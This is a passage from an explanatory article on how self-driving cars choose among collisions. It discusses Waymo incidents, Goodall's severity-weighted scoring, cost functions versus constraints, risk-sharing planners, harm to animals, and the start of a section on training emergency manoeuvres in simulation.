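# Crash avoidance in self-driving cars: what can be learned from scenarios and what must be specified

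## What a car must settle before a crash

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Crash avoidance is what that software does when a collision is imminent. It has perhaps a second to brake, steer or do both, and occasionally every available action leads to a collision. Engineers can write rules for choosing among these actions, or they can train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on large numbers of simulated and recorded emergencies. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about how much a network can learn this way. It may well learn how to swerve from scenarios alone, but it is harder to say whether it can also learn what is worse to hit or whether someone has to specify that.

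On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi, a Jaguar, was driving north at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV. The Jaguar braked but struck her near its front right headlight, and she reported minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her, and the company's own model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square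 of speed, so if the model is right, the human driver would have struck her with more than five times the energy.

The software had to work out three different things in that moment. The first, prediction, was where the girl would be over the next second and what would happen on each path the car might take. The second, control, was how to carry out the manoeuvre, for instance how hard the car could brake before its tyres lost their grip. The third, valuation, was which possible outcomes were worse than others.

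In Santa Monica it was easy to judge which outcome was better, since nobody would object to braking for a child. The choice would have been harder if the car would still have hit her at 14 mph after braking, while swerving left would have missed her but hit a waiting car with a family inside. Even perfect prediction and control would not settle that choice.

Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, drew much the same line. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, wrote down a simple score for any path X that a car might take:

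$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

The sum runs over the outcomes x that could follow from the path. P(x|X) is the probability of each outcome, s(x) is its severity, and the car takes the path with the lowest total. Prediction supplies P, valuation supplies s, and control determines which paths are candidates. Goodall thought the paths, outcomes and probabilities were the most technically complex part and the severities were the most morally difficult.

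In his example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back and causes a severe one if it does not. If the bus has a one-in-five chance of swinging back, the expected severity of squeezing past is 0.8 times that of a severe crash. Counting a moderate crash as 1, the head-on collision is the better choice if a severe crash is twice as bad (1 against 1.6), but squeezing past is better if a severe crash is only 1.1 times as bad (0.88 against 1). Better sensors could improve the one-in-five estimate, but they could not determine how much worse a severe crash is than a moderate one.

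In some systems, the three tasks are not visibly separate. In end-to-end driving, one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands, and no component inside it is labelled "severity". An evaluator can still ask three separate questions about the network's behaviour, one for each task.

### Why a perfect car still crashes

Better software won't remove the valuation problem, because a car can reach a state from which it will eventually collide, whatever path it takes next. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, a term from Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004). *The region of inevitable collision*, part of LaValle's textbook on motion planning (2020), gives the simple example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall.

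The number of such states grows quickly with speed. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and reacts without delay, it needs about 3.6 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 14.4 metres from 34 mph. If a child steps out three metres ahead and there is no room to steer, a car at 17 mph will hit her whatever its software does. At 10 mph it would stop with more than a metre to spare.

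This is why NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car in Santa Monica showed appropriate caution before the girl appeared, given that it was so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human cannot show whether it did, because it places the human in the same situation as the car, after the approach. Valuation therefore starts before the emergency. A car that passes a line of stopped vehicles at 17 mph rather than 10 has already accepted a little more risk to someone it cannot see in order to save a little time.

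A car could be sure of never entering an inevitable collision state only if it knew what everyone else was about to do. Benenson, Fraichard and Parent (2008) argued in *Achievable safety of driverless ground vehicles* that the usual notion of safety does not apply to a car whose sensors give it partial and uncertain knowledge of its surroundings. Fraichard explains the problem in a later article for a general audience. If the software allows for every position that other road users could physically reach, those positions soon cover the whole road and no path counts as safe. If it uses probabilities instead, it can find a path, but it can only keep the risk low, not guarantee safety. He suggests a weaker guarantee that a car can meet, which is that it will be at rest whenever a collision happens. If everything that moves met this guarantee, there would be no collisions.

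A human driver can hit an automated car that has no room to escape. Goodall gives the example of an automated car stopped at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on every side and a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. Even if the car sees everything and reacts instantly, the truck will hit it because the car has nowhere to go. A similar crash happened in San Francisco in January 2025. A Waymo car with nobody inside had stopped in a queue in the middle of three lanes, with another car stopped behind it. An SUV pushed that car into the Waymo after approaching at what the company's filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, calls an extreme rate of speed. One person died, and NBC Bay Area counted seven vehicles in the wreckage.

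Many crashes involving driverless cars now happen when another vehicle hits them from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a light. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports from all operators of automated cars with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated cars were hit about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle, while the ratio for human drivers was one to one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers in the same areas did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.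 Good software seems to prevent most of the collisions that the car would otherwise cause, but a much smaller share of those that other people cause.

These counts don't show how many of the struck cars could have avoided the collision, which is hard to establish even afterwards. According to LaValle's textbook, there is no known practical way to determine accurately whether a given state is an inevitable collision state. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) takes the recorded movements of the surrounding vehicles as known and searches for any path, within the limits of tyre grip, that would have missed them all. If there is none, it classes the collision as unavoidable from that moment. A car on the road has no recording of the next three seconds, so when it treats a collision as unavoidable, meaning that every action ends in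 contact with something, it is acting on a high probability.

### How a driving program learns

A car's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into braking, steering and throttle. Engineers can write a policy by hand ("if the gap ahead is shorter than the stopping distance, brake fully") or train a neural network to serve as one. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the outputs are right on the training examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule.

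What counts as "right" depends on the kind of training. In imitation learning, it means close to what a human driver did in a recording. Goodall mentions ALVINN, an early Carnegie Mellon project whose small network learned to steer from two minutes of human driving. In reinforcement learning, the program has no driver to copy. It tries actions, a reward function scores each step or outcome, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scores higher. An engineer might give a point for every ten metres of progress and subtract a hundred for hitting a pedestrian. In preference learning, people pick the better of two possible actions, and the engineer fits a reward function to their choices.

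Learning by trial and error takes many failures. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) cites a flying robot that crashed more than 11,500 times while learning to navigate. Cars can't be trained this way around pedestrians, so most of this training takes place in simulation. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users react to what the car does. If it brakes, the simulated driver behind brakes too, or fails to. Road users in a replayed recording don't react. A recorded cyclist rides the same line even if the car swerves towards her, so a policy trained only on replays can learn that swerving is safer than it is.

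Engineers can also limit a policy from outside with constraints, which the car may not violate while any permitted action remains. Penalties, by contrast, can be traded against each other. If mounting the pavement carries a penalty of 50 points, the car will mount it whenever doing so avoids more than 50 points in other penalties. If staying off the pavement is a constraint, the car will stay off it regardless of those penalties, provided it has another permitted action. However, a constraint such as "never hit a person" can't guide the car's choice when every available action hits a person.

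The term "value function" causes more confusion than any of these because it has two meanings. Roff, a political theorist then at the Brookings Institution, calls it a double entendre because the software maximises its value function, while society wants the software to maximise society's values. Suppose a reward function takes away 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 1 point for hitting a parked van. Those penalties set how bad each crash is, and we call such a specification an explicit value function. Now suppose that the car, if it continues as it is, has a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian and a 50% chance of hitting the van. The risk to the pedestrian contributes −10 and the risk to the van −0.5, for a total of −10.5. Specialists in reinforcement learning call that total the value of the situation. We call it expected return, meaning the total future reward that the system can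 expect from where it is. A more skilful policy would have a better expected return in the same situation, but hitting the pedestrian would still count as 100 times as bad as hitting the van.

That rate of a hundred to one is an implied trade-off, and a policy can have one that nobody stated. If an engineer subtracts 100 points for any contact, the resulting car will treat hitting a pedestrian and hitting a van as equally bad, even though the engineer expressed no view on how the two compare.

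### Goodall's three phases

When Goodall began studying the subject, he knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. He argued that such cars will almost certainly crash, that some of their decisions before a crash are moral, and that there is no obvious way to put human morals into software. A human driver decides in the moment, under stress, but an automated car's makers write its logic months or years earlier, with time to think, so its decisions are harder to excuse. He proposed introducing rules, then learning, then explanation, as the technology allowed.

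The starting point is a set of rules that developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on and publish. Goodall wanted the rules to cover only what nearly everyone accepts: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who have no vehicle body around them) get priority. A numerical safety measure would break ties, although he saw serious faults in scoring all harm on one scale. The rules need to be public because manufacturers have a commercial motive to protect their own passengers at the expense of everyone else. No set of rules covers every case, so the car also needs a default for when no rule applies or the rules conflict. Goodall's default is "brake and evade".

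In the next phase, a neural network handles the cases that the rules leave open. It trains on simulated crashes and recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, while people score the possible actions as more or less ethical. He uses these scores because people recognise a bad choice more reliably than they can state the principle behind it. He compares this approach to translation software, which improved once programmers stopped writing grammar rules and let programs learn from text. He does not want the network simply to copy drivers, since a frightened driver may shove another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, while raters have time to consider what the driver should have done. The rules still limit what the network can do, because a network trained on too narrow a set of scenarios can learn morals that nobody intended.

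Finally, the system has to explain its decisions in natural language. If engineers don't know why a car acted as it did in a crash, they can't make sure it won't do so again. A network's bias towards the car's own occupants could also go unnoticed for years and show up only in long-run crash statistics.

The technical details in Goodall's paper are now dated. When he wrote it, Google's test cars had driven 435,000 miles under close human supervision, and he said the software for his second phase did not yet exist. For explanations he looked to rule extraction, which translates a network's internal workings into symbolic rules and was then still at the research stage. In 2026 NHTSA put the number of cars running the Waymo system involved in the Santa Monica incident at about 3,067. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company uses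 both fast and slow AI models to predict what other road users will do. Goodall's reasons for wanting rules, human raters and explanations depend much less on the state of the technology.

### Three answers

The most optimistic view is that everything can be learned. On this view, a network trained on enough emergencies will brake, swerve and choose between collisions acceptably, and nobody needs to write an explicit value function. Imitation learning is the strongest case for this view, since it uses no reward function. But engineers may still introduce values without noticing, through the drivers they choose for the network to copy or the way they score a crash.

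Roff argues that a car can learn the manoeuvre, but people have to supply the values. A learning system improves towards a target, so someone must specify what "right" means before training starts, and if nobody knows the right answer, the mathematics cannot produce it. She also thinks that philosophers' puzzles about whom to kill are a poor model for driving, because driving is a long series of decisions under uncertainty. The question about Waymo's speed near the school gives her some support on this point. Her claim about values would be harder to defend if a network could recover a sensible ranking of harms from human judgements that nobody had first turned into a ranking.

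In his second phase, Goodall assumes that a network can learn values from people's ratings of crashes. This is a third answer, in which the values can be learned too, but someone must choose the source, such as which raters score which crashes. The approach fails if people's judgements are too inconsistent to learn from, or if the network departs from them in emergencies that no rater scored.

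## Writing down how bad each crash would be

In Goodall's plan, engineers first write down how bad each kind of crash would be. They list the kinds of things a car can hit (people, animals, vehicles, debris) and give each kind of collision a severity on a chosen scale. Most of the difficulty is in choosing these severities. On the road, the software multiplies the severity of each possible collision on a path by its probability and adds up the results. The car then takes the path with the lowest total.

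A single severity number mixes two judgements: how badly each person would be hurt, and how much one person's injury should count against another's. The engineer can separate them by writing the harm on each path as the harm to the car's occupants plus w times the harm to everyone else. Only the occupants count if w is 0, and everyone counts equally if w is 1. As w grows, the car gives up more of its occupants' safety to protect others.

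### The bridge example with numbers

Goodall's bridge example shows the difference. The figures here are invented, because he gives none. Suppose again that the oncoming bus has a one-in-five chance of swinging back into its own lane. Leaving the bridge does 60 units of harm to the car's occupants and none to the people on the bus. Hitting the bus head-on does 30 to the car's occupants and 20 to those on the bus. If the car tries to squeeze past and the bus stays in the car's lane, they collide at their front corners, which does 40 to the car's occupants and 30 to those on the bus. Goodall notes that such an offset crash carries a greater risk of injury than a full frontal one.

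| Path | Expected harm | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 1, bus twice as likely to swing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 30 + 20w | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Squeeze past | 0.8 × (40 + 30w) | 56 | 80 | 42 |

With everyone counted equally (w = 1), the car should hit the bus head-on. Once w passes 1.5, it should drive off the bridge instead, although nothing about the road has changed. Better information can also change which path is best. If the bus has a 40% chance of swinging back, squeezing past has an expected harm of 0.6 × 70 = 42 at w = 1 and becomes the best path. It becomes the best path once that chance passes about 29%, so the car would have to tell a 20% chance from a 30% chance within a second or so.

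Goodall asks whether it matters if the bus is empty or has three passengers. In this sum, doubling the number of people on the bus has the same effect as doubling w. An investigator who saw the car drive off the bridge therefore couldn't tell from that alone whether its makers valued strangers highly or its software had counted many people on the bus.

Extreme values of w in either direction cause problems. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, doubt that owners would appreciate a car that sacrifices them for others. But hitting a pedestrian usually hurts the people in the car less than hitting another vehicle does, so a car that gives its occupants far more weight than everyone else will tend to hit the pedestrian.

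### Money and the helmet problem

Money is the most obvious scale, because insurers already put a price on damage. Goodall points out that a car that minimises cost will hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If injury is likely, it will hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, or the motorcyclist with a helmet rather than the one without, so people who paid for protection are more likely to be hit.

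A scale of predicted injuries has the same fault. Suppose a helmeted rider has a 20% chance of dying in a given collision and a bareheaded rider a 40% chance. Even if both estimates are accurate, a car that minimises predicted injuries would hit the rider who took precautions, and better estimates would only make it do so more consistently. Gerdes and Thornton add that cars which did this systematically would discourage people from wearing helmets, so minimising harm in each crash could increase it across all crashes.

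An engineer can leave helmets and safety ratings out of the severity function. The car then treats riders with and without helmets alike, and will sometimes hit the one who is more likely to die. It's harder to decide which other predictors of death to leave out. Goodall quotes crash statistics from the safety researcher Leonard Evans, in which a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision, and a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. Speed and angle of impact also predict death, and few people would object to the car using those. Whoever writes the severity function has to decide which risk factors the car may use, though laws in many countries already settle some of this for personal traits.

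### Ranking instead of measuring

Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton suggest avoiding most of this by ranking what the car should not hit. It should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless that is the only way to avoid a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit anything else unless that is the only way to obey the first two rules.

The rules deliberately refer to collisions, not injuries. To follow them, a car only has to sort objects into categories, which takes far less information than predicting what a collision would do to a particular cyclist. Whether the cyclist is wearing a helmet doesn't affect the car's choice. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the ranking will sometimes give a worse result, for example when the car causes expensive damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think the public might accept that in return for cars designed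 with a clear respect for human life.

The ranking seems less attractive when both options could kill someone. A car that followed it strictly would hit a van head-on at 50 mph to avoid brushing a cyclist's elbow, however many people were in the van. An engineer could add exceptions for speed and for the number of people, but each exception would make the ranking more like the injury scale it was meant to replace.

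Uncertain classification is a problem for any scheme. Gerdes and Thornton show a street of parked cars beside a laser scan of the same street, which gives a much poorer picture than a human driver gets. They say that recognition of pedestrians and cyclists is less than 100% accurate and may miss posture or orientation, and they question the value of detailed injury calculations when it's uncertain what the objects are.

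One advantage of a sum of severities is that it can account for uncertainty about what an object is. Suppose a dark shape in the lane is probably a bin bag, but there is a 30% chance that it is a person crouching, and the only way round it is into a parked car. Score hitting a person at 100, a parked car at 10 and a bag at 1. Driving on has an expected severity of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1 = 30.7, which is more than 10, so the car should hit the parked car. A car that ranked the outcomes using only the most likely label would treat the shape as a bag and drive over it.

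With these scores, the car should swerve whenever the chance that the object is a person is above about 9%. If the engineer scores a person at 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.9%, and the car will hit many parked cars to avoid bin bags. The severities therefore set how sure the car must be that the object isn't a person before it drives on. The calculation also depends on the 30% estimate, which comes from a classifier that may be badly overconfident about unusual shapes.

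### How far a car can predict injury

Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, built an injury scale for a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. They rated pedestrian injuries by impact speed, citing British records of 108 collisions in which no pedestrian died below 30 km/h, 13% died at 40 to 50 km/h and half died above 60 km/h. This is a small sample, and the share who died drops from 13% at 40 to 50 km/h to 11% at 50 to 60 km/h, which can hardly be a real effect.

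Pickering and Burnham rated how bad a crash would be for the people in the car by how far the car's front would crumple. They fitted a simple spring model to a detailed crash simulation of a Toyota Yaris. The model predicts the crumpling from mass and speed, quickly enough for use on the road. They then divided both scales into five bands and gave the bands penalties of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 per person, with intermediate values for crashes between bands. These numbers are the squares of 1! through 5!. They wanted a steep scale so that the car would give high priority to avoiding the worst crashes, but the injury data don't determine this particular curve.

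In their simulations, the car brakes hard over the last ten metres. With one person aboard, a barrier on one path and one pedestrian on the other, a car travelling at 12 metres per second before braking hits the barrier, at a cost of 0.76 against 0.95 for the pedestrian. At 16 metres per second it hits the pedestrian, at a cost of 13.4 against 16.0 for the barrier. They place this switch at 20 metres per second in their commentary but at 16 in their figures. With two people aboard and two pedestrians in the way, a car travelling at 16 metres per second again steers into the pedestrians, at a cost of 26.8 against 38.0 for the barrier.

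Much of this comes from how the two scales are aligned. Pickering and Burnham placed the middle bands so that hitting a pedestrian at about 35 mph counts the same as a crash that just uses up the car's crumple zone does for an occupant. In the British records, every pedestrian hit at around that speed was severely or fatally injured, yet Pickering and Burnham class crashes that stay within the crumple zone as low risk for the occupant. If they had scored the pedestrians one band higher, the car would have hit the barrier in every case above.

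### Costs and constraints

Once engineers have their severities, they still need to get them into the software that steers the car. Gerdes and Thornton explain this with optimal control, a method in which the controller picks the steering, braking and throttle that minimise a cost. For a car that is simply following a path, the cost might be

$$J = C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \left|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)\right|$$

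where e(i) is the car's distance from the desired path at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path. A crash can go in as one more term, with its severity as the weight. Gerdes and Thornton compare this with consequentialism, the view in ethics that the right action is the one with the best consequences.

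An engineer who wants the car always to put avoiding pedestrians ahead of smooth steering might give hitting a pedestrian a penalty of a million. This causes two problems. First, when some penalties are orders of magnitude larger than others, the mathematics becomes poorly conditioned. Tiny errors in the large terms swamp the small ones, and the controller may produce jerky or extreme commands. Second, remote possibilities dominate the car's decisions. If hitting a pedestrian has a penalty of a million and an abrupt lane change has a penalty of 5, a one-in-100,000 chance that a shadow is a pedestrian has an expected penalty of 10, so the car swerves. Gerdes and Thornton see the same problem in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great.

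They prefer to make collision avoidance a constraint, which corresponds to rule-based (deontological) ethics. The controller then considers only paths that avoid other road users and chooses the one that minimises the remaining costs. The car will avoid a collision if any available action can prevent it, however abruptly it has to steer.

The trouble with constraints is that the car may be unable to meet them all at once. Gerdes and Thornton simulate a car that finds an obstacle blocking its lane, with a lane of oncoming traffic on one side and the shoulder on the other. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. That may be the safest thing for the car itself, but it now blocks the road for everyone behind. In a worse case, the car can't stop in time either, and no combination of steering and braking satisfies every constraint. Each extra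 constraint makes this more likely. The software still has to output something, so engineers use soft constraints, which in a standard form look like this:

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; J(u) + \sum_k \rho_k s_k \quad \text{subject to } g_k(u) \le s_k,\; s_k \ge 0$$

Here u stands for the car's controls, and g_k(u) ≤ 0 means that the controls respect limit k. The slack s_k measures how far the car exceeds that limit, and ρ_k is the penalty for each unit of excess. If the penalties are high enough, every slack is zero whenever some path respects all the limits. When no such path exists, the controller selects the path with the lowest total penalty. With a penalty of 1,000 for pedestrians, 100 for vehicles and 10 for lane markings, the car crosses a marking rather than hit a vehicle, and hits a vehicle rather than a pedestrian.

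Constraints are useful in ordinary driving because they prevent the controller from trading pedestrians' safety against comfort. But in an unavoidable collision, where the valuation matters most, the engineer still has to specify how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a van. The alternative to numerical weights is to have the controller first minimise violations of the pedestrian rule, then those of the vehicle rule, and so on, but this requires a written ranking, which is also an explicit value function.

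Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating collisions as constraints and traffic laws as costs, because in practice people weigh traffic laws against other aims. Drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a parked van, for example, and slightly exceed the speed limit. Crossing the centre line would have a low cost where overtaking is legal and a high one where the car can't see far enough ahead.

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, gives a more practical reason to keep moral requirements out of the cost function. Small changes to an objective can cause large and unpredictable changes in behaviour, and a single objective implicitly converts moral violations into units of travel time. Their system maximises progress on the task, but the whole policy must pass a separate moral test. Planning and robotics experts asked to build driving systems to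 a set of moral requirements made fewer errors and finished faster with this method than when they edited the decision-making model directly.

Their strictest test requires a policy with zero probability of ever reaching a forbidden state. If "has hit a pedestrian" is a forbidden state, probably no car that drives at all can pass. A less strict test adds up penalties for neglected duties and requires the expected total to stay under a tolerance. Somebody still has to choose the penalties and the tolerance, but the separation makes those numbers easier to find and correct, and it may well explain the lower error rate.

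### Planners that distribute risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the procedure into working software and published the code. At every time step, their planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm H that it would do, and the highest value along the path counts. For road user A in a collision with B,

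$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}, \qquad H = \sigma\left(k_1\,\Delta v_A + k_2 - k_0\right)$$

where m is mass and v_rel is the speed of one road user relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is moving and the angle at which they meet. Δv_A is the resulting change in A's speed. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and k₂ depends on the area of impact. If a 2,000 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kg, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.6 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.4. The constants come from US crash records, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for people outside them.

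H rises with the probability of at least a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so the scale treats all injuries above its threshold alike, whether the victim recovers in six months or dies. Faster impacts score higher, so the planner will still avoid most of the crashes that are most likely to kill. But the scale leaves out the judgment that injury is better than death, which Goodall thought nearly everyone would accept.

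The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, which works as a constraint. It may not overtake a cyclist if the risk exceeds the maximum, because it can stay behind. If no path meets the requirements, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and looks only at risk. The cost it then minimises is

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

J_B is the average risk across all road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. J_M depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, and slightly less weight to motorised road users, according to their mass.

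These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives the car's occupants a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.04, while another gives both a risk of 0.04, and the worst possible harm is the same on both. The average risk is 0.025 on the first path and 0.04 on the second, and the difference between the two risks is 0.03 on the first and zero on the second. With equal weights, the average and the difference add up to 0.055 for the first path and 0.04 for the second, so the planner chooses the second, which quadruples the occupants' risk without helping the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down, a familiar objection to valuing equality for its own sake. A low enough w_E would fix this case.

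Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some from recorded traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks that each group of road users faced, the car's risk was about the same under their planner as under the selfish one, while the risk to pedestrians and cyclists was much lower. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car, because a collision does them more harm. But in the crashes that occurred in the simulations, total harm to road users outside the car was similar under these two planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

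The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so these tests did not evaluate the responsibility term. Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to decide the weights and the maximum risk, and propose user studies to find out what people prefer.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that planners like this treat risk as the same from both sides of an encounter. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot can detect that driver, but the driver can't see the car. This objection is stronger than their claim that the earlier planner ignores differences in severity. That claim seems unfair, since the masses in the planner's harm formula already give a pedestrian and a car very different scores.

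Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway, with three versions of a planner. One minimised only the car's own risk, another minimised only the risk to others, and the third gave the two equal weight. In the bridge example, these correspond roughly to w = 0, a very large w, and w = 1. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, equal weighting raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The version that ignored the car's own risk had the highest total risk, because it put the car in much more danger with little benefit to anyone else. These figures are the planner's own risk scores rather than crashes, and the researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict the car. Still, moving from w = 0 to w = 1 seems to add little risk to the car.

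A learned driving system can also use a written harm formula. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same kind of harm equation as Geisslinger and colleagues and scores risk separately for the car and the other road user. Such a system can learn how to steer from simulated traffic while people specify the scale used to measure harm.

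### Where animals go on the list

All these planners count harm to people. Gerdes and Thornton propose a ranking that puts a dog under "any other object", at the same level as a traffic cone. Geisslinger and colleagues score a collision that hurts no human as zero, so if every path ends in some collision, hitting a dog adds nothing to the harm score.

This became a practical matter in San Francisco shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, when a driverless Waymo ran over KitKat, a cat who lived at a corner shop in the Mission District. Waymo told Mission Local (2025) that he had darted under the car as it pulled away after stopping for passengers. Mission Local (2025) later reported that video released in December contradicted that account.

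On 30 November another Waymo hit a small unleashed dog. A man who said he was riding in the car with his wife and children described the collision on Reddit. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reported that the dog was so badly injured that it had to be put down. Waymo said it was "dedicated to learning from this situation", according to The Independent's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*. A Waymo had also killed a small dog in the city in May 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*.

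The federal crash reporting system has a limited way to record a collision with a dog. Platform Aeronaut reproduces a filing, apparently about the November collision, in which a Waymo travelling at 20 mph "made contact with a domestic animal". The severity entry is property damage, with no reported injuries.

Public anger suggests that many people would consider hitting a pet much worse than damaging property. Jones reported that Waymo published a description of its safety design in December and denied that the description was a response to bad press. Price (2026) reports in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* that Musk used the phrase the following October while promoting a Tesla update meant to detect animals at night. A car has to detect a cat before a severity score for cats can be of any use.

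Someone has to decide in advance how much risk to people a car may take to avoid an animal it has seen. Suppose a serious human injury scores 1,000. If hitting a dog scores 1, the car may brake or swerve to avoid it as long as this raises the chance of seriously injuring someone, such as a child in the back seat or a motorcyclist behind, by no more than one in a thousand. If hitting a dog scores 10, the limit rises to one in a hundred, which most parents would find far too high. If it scores zero, the car may not add any risk. Animals left off the list still get a score, usually that of the category they fall into by default.

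### Rare dilemmas and routine driving

Roff thinks that effort spent on crash dilemmas is largely misdirected. In a trolley problem, someone makes a single choice, whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, and knows exactly what will follow. Any particular dilemma is rare on the road, so engineers would have to stage it hundreds or perhaps thousands of times to train a learning system on it. Roff is responding partly to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who defends these puzzles as a way to isolate assumptions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin also agrees with Goodall that programmers, unlike drivers, have time to think.

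The severities matter in ordinary driving as well as in clean dilemmas, which are probably rare, as Roff says. Gerdes and Thornton say people will judge ethically how closely a car follows the vehicle ahead and how much room it gives a pedestrian standing at a corner. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that speed limits and rules on safe distances already reflect how much risk a society accepts to keep traffic moving. Tolksdorf and colleagues mostly tested turns, merges and lane-following, and the weight on other people's risk changed what the car did. At one junction, the selfish version turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the equal-weight version waited for it to pass.

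Much of this is compatible with Roff's position. She wants more scrutiny of the objectives designers set and of how a system trades them off when they conflict, and a following distance is one such trade-off.

Routine choices matter because they are repeated. Suppose that moving half a metre closer to the centre line when passing a cyclist cuts collisions with cyclists from four to two per million passes, but raises collisions with oncoming cars from one to two. No single pass looks like a dilemma, because almost all of them end without a crash. Over ten million passes, though, the wider gap means 20 fewer collisions with cyclists and 10 more with oncoming cars. An engineer who sets the gap is choosing between these outcomes, even if she never wrote down how bad each kind of crash would be.

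## Training emergency manoeuvres in simulation

Even with a severity assigned to every kind of crash, the car must still carry out the least bad manoeuvre, often with its tyres close to sliding. A standard tool for this is model predictive control, a form of optimal control. Many times a second, it predicts where different sequences of commands would take the car and selects the best one. These predictions require a mathematical model of the car. Tyres near the limit of their grip behave in complicated ways, so an accurate model takes a long time to solve. Engineers can simplify the model to save time, but then it is least accurate in an emergency.

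Reinforcement learning does most of this computation before the emergency. During training, a computer simulates millions of steps, including thousands of crashes, and uses the results to adjust the weights of a neural network. On the road, the car only has to run the network once for each command.

### A policy trained on a racetrack

In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on race-car overtaking in simulation and tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car at a junction. They expected racing to be good practice for avoiding collisions because fast laps and last-second swerves both take a car close to the limit of its grip.

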